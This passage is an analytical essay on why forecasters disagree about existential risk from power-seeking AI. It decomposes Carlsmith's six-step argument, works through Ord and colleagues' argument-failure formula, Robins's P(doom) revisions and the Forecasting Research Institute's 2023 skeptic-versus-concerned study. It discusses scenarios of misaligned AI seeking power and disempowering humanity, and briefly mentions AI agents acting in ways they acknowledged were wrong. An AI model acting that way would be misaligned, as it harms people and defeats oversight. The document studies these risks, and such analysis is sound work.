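Lifland, one of the high reviewers, gives the same probabilities as Carlsmith for Timelines and Catastrophe. His product is 5.8 times Carlsmith's, a gap of ln 5.84 = 1.765 on a log scale. Disempowerment contributes ln(80/40) = 0.693, or 39% of the gap, Alignment difficulty 36%, High-impact failures 18% and Incentives 7%. Lifland's product is 58 times Aschenbrenner's, and Disempowerment is again the largest part of the gap at 34%, ahead of Timelines at 24%.

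A step's share of the gap can also be negative. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, giving a combined 42% to a world that has strong reasons to build APS systems and much trouble aligning them, twice his 21%. They then gave the remaining three steps a combined 0.5%, where he gave 25%. The product of their medians is about a 25th of Carlsmith's. Disempowerment accounts for 65% of that gap, while the first three steps narrow it. This fits the tournament's results, in which superforecasters remained far below the experts even on the assumption that general AI arrives.

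The calculation is unreliable when it includes very small probabilities. Nearly half of Thorstad's gap with Carlsmith comes from the 0.1% he put on Alignment difficulty. If he had written 1%, his total would have been ten times higher, and few people can say whether they believe a claim at 1% or 0.1%. His reasons are easier to assess than the exact figure. He wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he sets out five challenges to the mathematical results that others have offered in support of that idea.

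### Does multiplying steps bias the answer?

A person who splits a claim into many steps can arrive at a low probability without noticing how much the splitting lowered it. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspected that it lay behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate. People like to appear reasonably uncertain, so they put something near 50% on each step. Six steps at 50% give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Soares gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and arrived at about 2%.

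Part of the charge is that forecasters fail to condition later steps on earlier ones. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI. In an incompetent world, High-impact failures and Disempowerment each have a 90% chance, and in a competent world each has 10%. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, and a careless forecaster multiplies these averages to get 25%. But a high-impact failure is strong evidence that the world is incompetent, so it raises the chance of disempowerment to 82%, and the correct product is 41%. Most people find it hard to imagine a future where several surprising things have already happened, so they tend to set the later probabilities too low.

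Carlsmith answered that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. Treating a claim as a single step can hide how many things must happen for it to come true, so an argument should be split where its uncertainties are separate. But he accepted some of the criticism and said he was considering raising his Disempowerment figure, because a world that has suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be well on the way to losing control. Doubling that figure would raise his total to about 10%.

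Carlsmith and Soares also estimated a three-step version, which gives a rough test of how much the number of steps matters. Carlsmith's figures were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, as his six-step figures did. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six. Changing the number of steps changed neither man's estimate much, while their estimates differ about fifteenfold. The test is weak, because Carlsmith already knew his six-step answer and Soares came up with his six figures on the spot, but it suggests that they differ mostly about AI and about how well governments and companies would respond to it. Soares expected people to squander any warning, and pointed to how little he thought the coronavirus pandemic would do to stop risky virus research. Carlsmith thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and perhaps threats of war. Soares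 agreed that it might, but thought an AI able to do that and no more was very unlikely.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had broken catastrophe, rather than survival, into steps. Requiring a chain of steps makes any outcome look unlikely, so Soares proposed a chain for survival, in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares offered as an illustration and not as his own estimates, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that we might survive without all three. That is true, but the same objection applies to his own chain, since catastrophe might come without all six of his steps. Trying both chains is still a useful check, because a forecaster who gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from one and a 22.5% chance of survival from the other has left 72.5% unexplained.

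### Catastrophes outside the chain

Carlsmith acknowledged that the product of his six probabilities is a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone. Someone might build an APS system out of curiosity in a world without strong incentives to do so, or deploy one by accident. He added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes that people might cause with obedient AI systems, and those from misaligned AI that never seeks power. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can make a risk look small by moving part of it into a neighbouring category.

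Lifland put 30% on Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% on existential catastrophe from AI by any route, so the routes Carlsmith omits account for at most a quarter of his total. If others' estimates divide similarly, those routes can explain a difference of a few percentage points between two people, but not one as large as the difference between Thorstad and Soares.

Some reviewers' totals do not match their own steps. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, yet he gave a total of 65%. He was wary of the multiple-stage fallacy and thought forecasters owe some deference to pessimists, a consideration that none of the six steps covers. About 16% of the logarithmic gap between his stated total and Carlsmith's product is not attributable to any step. Anyone who uses the method should report such a remainder, because spreading it over the six steps would misstate what Kokotajlo believes about each.

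The superforecasters' stated 1% is about five times the 0.2% product of their step estimates. The mismatch could be a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy. Good Judgment had added a question about this fallacy to the survey. The mismatch could also come from taking medians, which can produce one even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters give two steps 100% and 40%, 40% and 100%, and 40% and 40%. The median for each step is 40%, so the product of the medians is 16%, but the median of the forecasters' individual products is 40%.

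Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not moved him much, he was unsure how well their record on short-range questions applies to forecasts for 2070, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. These reasons would justify ignoring almost any disagreement of this kind, though he conceded that the result had made him somewhat more skeptical of his model.

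### The same step, understood differently

The shares assume that both people are estimating the same thing, and the reviews show that they often were not.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith meant different things by planning. Garfinkel counts a system as planning only if it uses simulated experience to improve its general way of acting, which rules out a simple network with frozen weights. Carlsmith requires only that the system predict the results of possible actions before choosing one, which a frozen network could do. Since a system must plan to count as APS, this difference may explain some of the gap between Garfinkel's 30% and Carlsmith's 65% for Timelines.

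Garfinkel was also unsure what would count as disempowerment. He asked whether humans would count as disempowered in a world like that of economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, where computer copies of human minds run the economy, and he could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith said it would depend on whether the copies are human and on how deliberately people had handed over power.

Soares replaced the definition of APS systems with his own idea of AI capable of long and deep chains of reasoning. He said that this probably moved some of his disagreement with Carlsmith from one step to another. The change doesn't affect his total estimate, but each step's calculated share of the disagreement partly reflects the difference in definitions.

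The last step, Catastrophe, differs from the others because it depends on what one values as well as on what AI systems would do if they held power forever. Aschenbrenner gave 50% because he thought the systems' values would probably be only slightly off, and might even be better than ours. Carlsmith considered the superforecasters' 40% largely a matter of ethics, on which he saw little reason to defer to them. Values enter the risk estimate because the definition of catastrophe refers to the value of the future. Stopping at the previous step, Disempowerment, removes them. Carlsmith's figure is then 5.4% and the superforecasters' product 0.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 25-fold to 10-fold.

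Dividing the argument into different steps might help with some of this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, whereas Carlsmith has a single step for alignment difficulty. Garfinkel preferred a direct question about power-seeking because he could easily imagine an AI that ignores fire-exit signs, and so is misaligned in one respect, but has thoroughly learned not to hurt anyone. The choice matters little for the arithmetic, since the share of a merged step is the sum of the shares of its parts, but it matters more for what people have in mind when they answer.

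### A map that users fill in themselves

At the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers work on research projects, a team led by Sean Herrington built a website that lets anyone make this kind of comparison. The user chooses an outcome, such as existential catastrophe or the death of everyone, and a period, such as 30 years. The site then divides the possible futures into branches, first by whether AI makes the danger worse and then by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. The single-AI branch divides again by whether the AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing and, if so, whether it expects the danger to occur.

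Carlsmith multiplies probabilities along one chain of steps, while the map adds up the risk from every branch, so it covers all routes to catastrophe. Building the map led the team to consider it much more likely that powerful, well-meaning AI systems would cause a disaster by mistake, a possibility they had given little thought to before.

Users set their own probabilities, either as single values or as ranges. If they enter ranges, the site calculates how uncertain the total is and which answer would reduce that uncertainty most. Its sensitivity analysis takes the derivative of the total with respect to each probability to show where a change of mind would matter most. In Carlsmith's chain, this derivative is the total divided by the step's probability, so raising Disempowerment by ten percentage points would add 1.3 points to his total, and raising Timelines by the same amount would add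 0.8.

A crux analysis compares two saved worldviews. In the team's example, person A puts the chance of catastrophe in a world of several AIs at 10%, and B puts it at 15%. Adopting the other person's figure would move A's total 2.2 points towards B's, or B's total 2.4 points towards A's. The movements differ because A considers that kind of world 44% likely and B considers it 48% likely. Adopting the other person's figure can also widen the gap. If A is more pessimistic than B about every branch except one, accepting B's figure for that branch moves A's total further from B's. The site includes worldviews for prominent people, but an AI wrote these from public statements and those people have not endorsed them, so a crux analysis between two of them has the same weakness as the 2017 fault tree.

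The team wanted a structure that people of any outlook could accept, and as a result left out some of the questions that users care about most. One commenter saw no use for the branch about an AI's internal model and wanted questions about how suddenly AI will advance, whether present alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another thought the most important question was whether states would agree on a strong enough ban. A team member conceded that parts of any shared tree will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

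*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* explains this as a difference in primitives, the basic concepts a person uses to think about a subject. One forecaster may use a single concept of institutional competence where another sees several unrelated questions about particular governments. The essay proposes that two such people each draw their own tree and then put probabilities on the other's. Soares has done half of this by putting probabilities on Carlsmith's six steps. Carlsmith said he would like to think more about which version of Soares's chain for survival he could endorse, and what probabilities he would give it.

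## The chance that the argument itself is wrong, from particle colliders to AI

Multiplying six probabilities gives a sensible risk figure only if the six-step argument is sound. The argument might leave out a step or rest on a mistaken idea of how AI systems behave, and none of the six numbers measures the chance of that. So two forecasters can agree on all six probabilities and still reach very different risk estimates because they disagree about whether to trust the argument. The clearest treatment of this problem comes from a debate about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth.

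### Why a one-in-a-billion risk is usually larger

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, concluded that the risk from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was larger than the official estimates. They argued that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe assuming its own argument is sound, while a reader needs the probability without that assumption. They did not claim to have found an error in the physics.

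Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement "the argument is sound". If the catastrophe happens, it happens either with the argument sound or with the argument unsound, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, each term on the right is a conditional probability times the probability of its condition:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument holds. The reader has to supply P(not A), the probability that the argument fails, and P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if it does.

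Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the reader sees a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would still leave only a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would barely change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

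### How often published arguments fail

The chance that the report is seriously flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, in which journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. The study's statistical model put the rate between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even this range is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

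People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though an error can kill the patient. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying, and audits of spreadsheets in use found errors in around 88% of them.

An argument can be wrong in its calculations, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete, since nobody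 yet knew about radioactive heating.

None of these rates is exactly the probability the formula requires. Rounding errors rarely reverse a conclusion, so 11% is too high an estimate for the chance of a fatal flaw, and retraction rates in medicine may be a poor guide to physics. Still, these rates make it hard to believe that any argument has less than a one in a billion chance of being wrong.

### The collider safety reports

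The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island prompted an early version of the worry that an argument about risk could itself be wrong. Some physicists had speculated that the collider might produce a strangelet, a clump of exotic matter that could convert the whole planet into strange matter. A 1999 analysis noted that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions throughout the universe, and put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the analysis's upper bound on the annual risk.

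In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to make observations if the planet had been destroyed. Their corrected analysis put an even lower bound on the risk, under one in a trillion per year, but expert reviewers had still missed a flaw in an argument about the safety of the whole planet.

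The main worry about the LHC was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a later legal analysis, found no published odds of such a disaster, though Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the safety study, had spoken at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It objects that such a number is much smaller than the chance that the number is wrong. If there is even a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the total chance of disaster could be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were below 10⁻³⁶, and it is difficult to see how anyone could know that.

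The study behind Mangano's remark was nevertheless well built, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, because it did not depend on a single argument. Its first argument was that any such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and we would already know from cosmic rays whether they were dangerous. If that argument also failed, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Two independent arguments that each have a one in a thousand chance of failing have only a one in a million chance of both failing. Arguments that come from the same people and share some physics are not fully independent, so combining them reduces the chance of error by less than this.

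Whether the remaining risk was acceptable depended on the fallback figure, the probability of disaster if the safety argument was wrong. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive the probability of disaster had to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the fallback figure had to be under 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues saw no argument for a number that low. A physicist could reply that a mistake in a safety report does little to make a planet-destroying black hole likely, and that 0.15% is generous. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it shows that the fallback figure is the number the two sides need to discuss.

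Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything. No argument for the safety of dropping a pencil is infallible, but without any plausible mechanism, dropping it is no more likely to end the world than not dropping it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% chance still raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

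### What the formula does to a high figure

P(X) is a weighted average of the report's figure and the fallback, so it always lies between them. If the report's figure is one in a billion, nearly any fallback is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. If the figure is 42%, most people choose a lower fallback, so doubt lowers the estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that a risk that is already high cannot really be two orders of magnitude higher, but it could be orders of magnitude lower.

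Take a model of AI risk that gives 42%. One forecaster trusts it at 40% and has a fallback of 1%:

0.40 × 42% + 0.60 × 1% = 17.4%

Another accepts every number inside the model but trusts it at 2%, with a fallback of 0.1%:

0.02 × 42% + 0.98 × 0.1% = 0.94%

Their figures differ more than eighteenfold, but the two forecasters would find no disagreement if they went through the model step by step, as Carlsmith's reviewers did. They differ in how much they trust the argument and in their fallback. Here trust matters more. If the first forecaster adopted only the second's fallback, the 17.4% would fall to 16.9%, whereas adopting only the second's level of trust would lower it to 1.8%. More than half of that 1.8% would come from the fallback. The lower a person's trust in the argument, the more their answer depends on the fallback, a number they may never have examined.

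Distrust of this kind was part of the 2023 dispute, in which the skeptics doubted long theoretical arguments, but it probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. For distrust alone to lower a model's estimate of 42% to the skeptics' median of 0.12%, a person would have to give the model less than a 0.3% chance of being right, even if they assumed there was no risk when the model was wrong.

The error rates from medicine and physics don't help us choose between 40% and 2%. The arithmetic in an AI risk argument is trivial. The danger is that its concepts don't fit the systems people will actually build, which would be a failure of theory like Kelvin's. We can't calculate how often that happens because we have no collection of past arguments about superhuman AI.

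### From 2.76% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published enough of his working to show how much these choices matter. In June 2025, he went through the "Doom Train", a list of eleven claims drawn up by Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins 2025). Each claim is a reason why AI might not lead to doom, and someone who rejects all of them stays on the train to doom. Robins went through the claims again fourteen months later in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins 2026).

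| Claim on the Doom Train | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| 5. AI development is safe | 20% | 30% |
| 6. Capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | merged with 5 | merged with 5 |
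| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| 8. Superalignment is tractable | 20% | 20% |
| 9. After superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| 11. "Doomerism" is bad epistemology | no figure | no figure |

"Soon" in claim 1 meant "by 2040". Robins took claims 5 and 6 together to mean that people would notice a misaligned AI and stop it in time. Superalignment means getting an AI that is far more intelligent than people to do what its makers want.

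If the claims form a tree instead of a single chain, Robins's 2026 percentages combine to an inside-view figure of 42.22%, which is the chance of doom his model gives before any discount for the model being wrong. An AI that turns out to be good, unambitious or successfully aligned still leads to doom 20% of the time, because Robins gave claim 9 only 80%. About 33 of the 42 points come from misaligned AI that nobody stops, and about 9 come from AI that does not seek to conquer anything or does what its makers want.

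In June 2025 the inside-view estimate had been 30.63%. Robins thought this was far too high and multiplied it by three factors: 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. The product of these factors is 0.09, which gives the published estimate of 2.76%.

Robins called these numbers Bayes factors, but he multiplied probabilities by them, and Bayes factors multiply odds. Applied to odds, the same factors would have given 3.8%. The error matters more when the inside view is high. His method turns an inside view of 100% into 9%, so no argument for doom, however good, could have raised his estimate any higher. In Ord and colleagues' formula, this is equivalent to giving his model a 9% chance of being right and putting the chance of catastrophe at zero if it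 is wrong.

Within days, after reading Anthropic's experiments on misaligned behaviour in AI agents, Robins cut his probability that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. This lowered claim 7 to 25% and raised the inside view to about 37.5%. With the discount unchanged, the result was 3.38%. Shapira then persuaded him in a recorded debate, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, to accept weaker discounts of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised the result to about 8%.

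| | Inside view | Trust in the model | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.63% | 9% | 0 | 2.76% |
| Late June 2025 | 37.5% | 9% | 0 | 3.38% |
| Debate with Shapira | 37.5% | 22.4% | 0 | about 8% |
| August 2026 | 42.22% | 40% | 0.88% | 17.42% |

By August 2026 Robins considered the original discount completely wrong. He now thought that past failed prophecies, mostly from cranks and zealots, were the wrong comparison for leading scientists' warnings about their own field. He also argued that humans could never have observed their own extinction, so its absence from the record proves nothing. Tegmark and Bostrom made the same point about the collider, but it doesn't apply to the whole record. In 2025 Robins had also counted predictions of mass famine and worldwide totalitarianism. People could have lived to see those come true, so their failure is still some evidence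 that forecasters of doom exaggerate.

He now called his trust in insiders politically naive. Developers might see the danger and judge the risk worth taking, or want to stop but be unable to while their rivals carry on, and officials might have missed the danger. He still deferred only to superforecasters, though less than before. Their record is on short-range questions, and they had given AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad only a 2.3% chance. So he gave 60% weight to their latest median, 0.88%, and 40% to his own model. He admits the 60% is largely arbitrary.

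The 0.88% is the probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is a different outcome from the one in the rest of his calculation. The mismatch hardly matters here, because replacing the 0.88% with zero would lower his total by only half a percentage point.

### How much of the change was evidence

Robins's figure rose by a factor of 6.3 between the first post and the last. He would have published 3.8% if he had applied the old discount to the new inside view, and 12.8% if he had applied the new discount to the inside view of June 2025. Measured on a log scale, as with Carlsmith's steps, the change in the inside view accounts for about 17% of the rise, whichever change is applied first, and the change in the discount accounts for the rest.

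That 17% is the net effect of changes in both directions. A year of progress in AI agents and mathematics made Robins more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040. AI systems had also taken actions that they acknowledged were wrong, which counted against claim 4. He had already partly conceded that claim when Shapira argued with him, and he also mentions a general drift in his views on morality. In the other direction, a series of alarming but limited incidents had made companies and officials pay attention, and he became more hopeful that people would stop a dangerous AI in time. That change alone lowered the inside view by nearly five points.

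The superforecasters accounted for nearly half of the discount. Dropping their part of it doubled his trust in the model, from 20% to 40%. Dropping the part for insiders multiplied his trust by 1.67, and dropping the part for history multiplied it by 1.33.

Evidence and method overlap somewhat here. Robins says that he was wrong to defer to insiders, but also that they have since become much more vocal. If we count that entire change as evidence, evidence explains about 45% of the rise. The Olympiad result also arrived after the first post and played some part in lowering his opinion of superforecasters. Still, on Robins's own account, most of the sixfold increase in his estimate of doom came from reconsidering whom to trust rather than from the year's news, which a reader who saw only the two headlines might not realize.

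### Objections to discounting

A discount for argument failure can count the same doubt twice. Robins's model already includes a 30% chance that people stop a rogue AI and a 20% chance that superalignment is tractable. Superforecasters may give low figures because they think these outcomes are more likely than he does. If so, their disagreement is a reason to change those two numbers, and once he has changed them, it is no longer a separate reason to distrust the model. For example, someone whose inside view is 60% might lower it to 42% out of general modesty and then multiply by 40% for trust in the model, which gives 17%. That is equivalent to trusting the original 60% estimate at only 28%. To avoid this, a forecaster can list the ways the argument could fail that none of its steps already covers, such as a way to avoid catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

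Shapira would have preferred to drop the separate discounts and make every doubt a stop on the train. Having all the doubts in one place would make overlaps easier to see. But getting off the train means escaping doom, so a stop called "the argument has some other flaw" implies a fallback of zero, meaning no chance of doom if the argument has such a flaw.

A deeper difficulty is that choosing a fallback can amount to assuming the answer. A flaw in an argument for catastrophe does not show that we are safe, because AI might be dangerous for a different reason, or the flaw might be that the argument was too optimistic. With a fallback of 50%, doubt would raise the model's 42% estimate to 46.8%. Robins used the superforecasters' median as his fallback, but that is their overall estimate, which already reflects whatever trust they place in arguments for doom. The formula requires the probability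 he would give if he learned that his own argument had a fatal flaw. If that figure is 1%, he should be able to give reasons for it, just as Ord and colleagues wanted reasons for a fallback below 0.15%.

People are also tempted to doubt only the arguments they dislike. The three discounts Robins applied in 2025 all lowered his estimate, and Shapira suspected that with a little brainstorming they could find other considerations that would raise it. He suggested the Earth's history of mass extinctions, which Robins thought was weak evidence about one particular cause in the next twenty years. Shapira also remarked that the calculation had ended up at 3%, exactly where Robins's intuition already was. Robins replied that he had been weighing those considerations all along, and that they had produced the intuition. An outsider can't tell which came first, though Robins's intuition did stay near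 5% after the calculation had moved to 8%.

It is fairer to apply the same doubt to both sides. Suppose the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 each gave a 10% chance that their own reasoning was flawed, and each used the other's estimate as the fallback. The concerned group's estimate would fall from 20% to 18%, the skeptics' would rise from 0.12% to 2.1%, and the gap between them would shrink from about 170-fold to less than ninefold. As with the colliders, equal doubt changes the low estimate by a much larger factor.

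The skeptics could answer that their 0.12% already allows for mistakes, as a good forecast should. But if it includes a 10% chance that their reasoning is wrong, they must also believe that the chance of catastrophe would be at most 1.2% even in that case, and it would be worth asking them why.

### Belief and plausibility

Someone who has no idea what the fallback should be doesn't have to choose one. Lohn suggests replacing the single probability with two numbers, belief and plausibility, from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The difference between the two is called ignorance.

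Lohn uses the example of a die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know that one of the six sides has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could have stars too. If someone asked you for a probability, you might say 1/3, based on the sides you have seen, and they could not tell from your answer that you had seen only half the die.

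In this calculation, an analyst treats an expert's limited reliability as ignorance. If an expert is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of safety, and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the analyst multiplies both numbers by 0.3. This gives 6% for catastrophe and 24% for safety, and the analyst assigns the remaining 70% to ignorance.

The same step works on the 42% model with 40% trust. The evidence for catastrophe becomes 0.4 × 42% = 16.8%, the evidence for safety becomes 0.4 × 58% = 23.2%, and the remaining 60% is ignorance. Belief is therefore 16.8% and plausibility is 100% − 23.2% = 76.8%. Ord and colleagues' formula gives the same range if the fallback runs from zero to 100%. The earlier figure of 17.4%, which used a 1% fallback, is almost at the bottom of this range.

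Converting the range back into one number brings the problem back. Lohn's formula for probability leaves ignorance out, so it gives 16.8 / (16.8 + 23.2), which is 42% again, and the discount disappears. Dividing this way implicitly assumes that the unknown part of the world resembles the known part, which makes the fallback 42% too. Robins assumed that the unknown part was far safer.

Ignorance also affects how experts' figures combine. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence of safety, so their combined belief in catastrophe rises to 32%. If those percentages represent certainty that nothing will happen, the combined belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Someone who asked each expert only for a single percentage couldn't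 tell these cases apart. The 32% figure assumes that the experts have separate evidence, but people who estimate AI risk have mostly read the same arguments. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends a different method, which gives a result between their individual figures.

Lohn concedes that the rules for combining evidence sometimes give paradoxical answers, and that people have had much less practice at judging belief than probability. A range from 16.8% to 76.8% is also of limited use to a regulator who has to make a decision. The lower end is more useful because it is the trust placed in the model multiplied by the model's figure. Two people who disagree about the fallback can still agree that the risk is at least 16.8% if they both accept the model's figure and the 40% trust in it.

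For the forecaster who trusted the model at 2%, the range runs from a belief of 0.84% to a plausibility of 98.84%, because rejecting the model also means giving up nearly all of its evidence for safety. Distrusting the argument therefore leaves this forecaster almost completely ignorant about the risk. Putting the risk below 1% requires independent reasons to expect that things will go well, and an opponent who wants to change the forecaster's mind would do better to ask about those reasons than to defend the model again.

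## Eight weeks of discussion between skeptics and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave 22 people eight weeks to discuss why they expected advanced AI to go well or badly. Eleven thought a catastrophe very unlikely, and eleven thought it a serious possibility. Critics of FRI's 2022 tournament had said its participants failed to agree because they debated too little while answering dozens of other questions. This time Rosenberg and colleagues kept the group small, limited it to one subject and supplied moderators. The two sides still disagreed widely at the end. The journal version of the study is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration" and appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

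### Who took part and what they did

FRI recruited the skeptics from the tournament. All eleven had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had impressed FRI's staff or other participants with their written reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people it expected to give a probability above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several members of the concerned group had good public records in short-range forecasting.

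This selection guaranteed a gap between the two groups at the start. FRI did not look for people with estimates between 1% and 10%, who might have been the easiest to persuade in either direction. The results therefore show how much disagreement remains after discussion between people chosen for their opposing views, and provide little evidence about how informed people in general would respond.

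The two groups debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, under a strict definition that counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022. A future in which all humans chose to become digital minds would not count as a catastrophe.

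FRI paid participants for up to ten hours a week. Most of the argument took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of dispute and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

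The skeptics had extra preparation. They read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue that AI could transform the world within decades, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three hour-long sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar preparation in skeptical arguments for the concerned group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

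So it would be hard to argue that the skeptics kept their views because they had not heard the case for concern. It is less clear whether the concerned group gave the skeptics' case the same attention. They may have needed fewer hours because they already knew the field, but they also had less time to explain their own views.

### How far the estimates moved

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
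|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptical group, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell, but by only 8% in log odds. The median skeptic would have needed evidence with a combined Bayes factor of about 333 to reach the concerned median at the start, and about 208 at the end.

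The skeptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Five of them raised their estimates, four lowered theirs, and one entered a higher number to correct a typing error.

In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. But three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the skeptics. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason, and another from 25% to 20%. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the strict definition of catastrophe, which changed the kind of disaster they expected more than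 how worried they were. The sixth gave no explanation. At most two or three of the six could have lowered their estimates because of what the skeptics told them.

The news also exposed a problem with asking people what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered those estimates substantially because policymakers were taking notice. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as inconsistent, but it might not be, since a change in the public mood makes many policies more likely, while a question about one policy covers only that policy. Still, the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about people's forecasts of their own opinions.

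Estimates also varied within each group. By the end, the skeptics ranged from one in a million to 2%, while the lowest estimate in the concerned group was 2.4%. In odds, the highest and lowest skeptics were much further apart than the two groups' medians. One skeptic remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", which would make little sense coming from someone whose estimate was one in a million.

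### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. Participants might not have engaged with each other's arguments, or they might have different expectations of what will happen by 2030, different expectations for the longer run, or different worldviews on matters well beyond AI.

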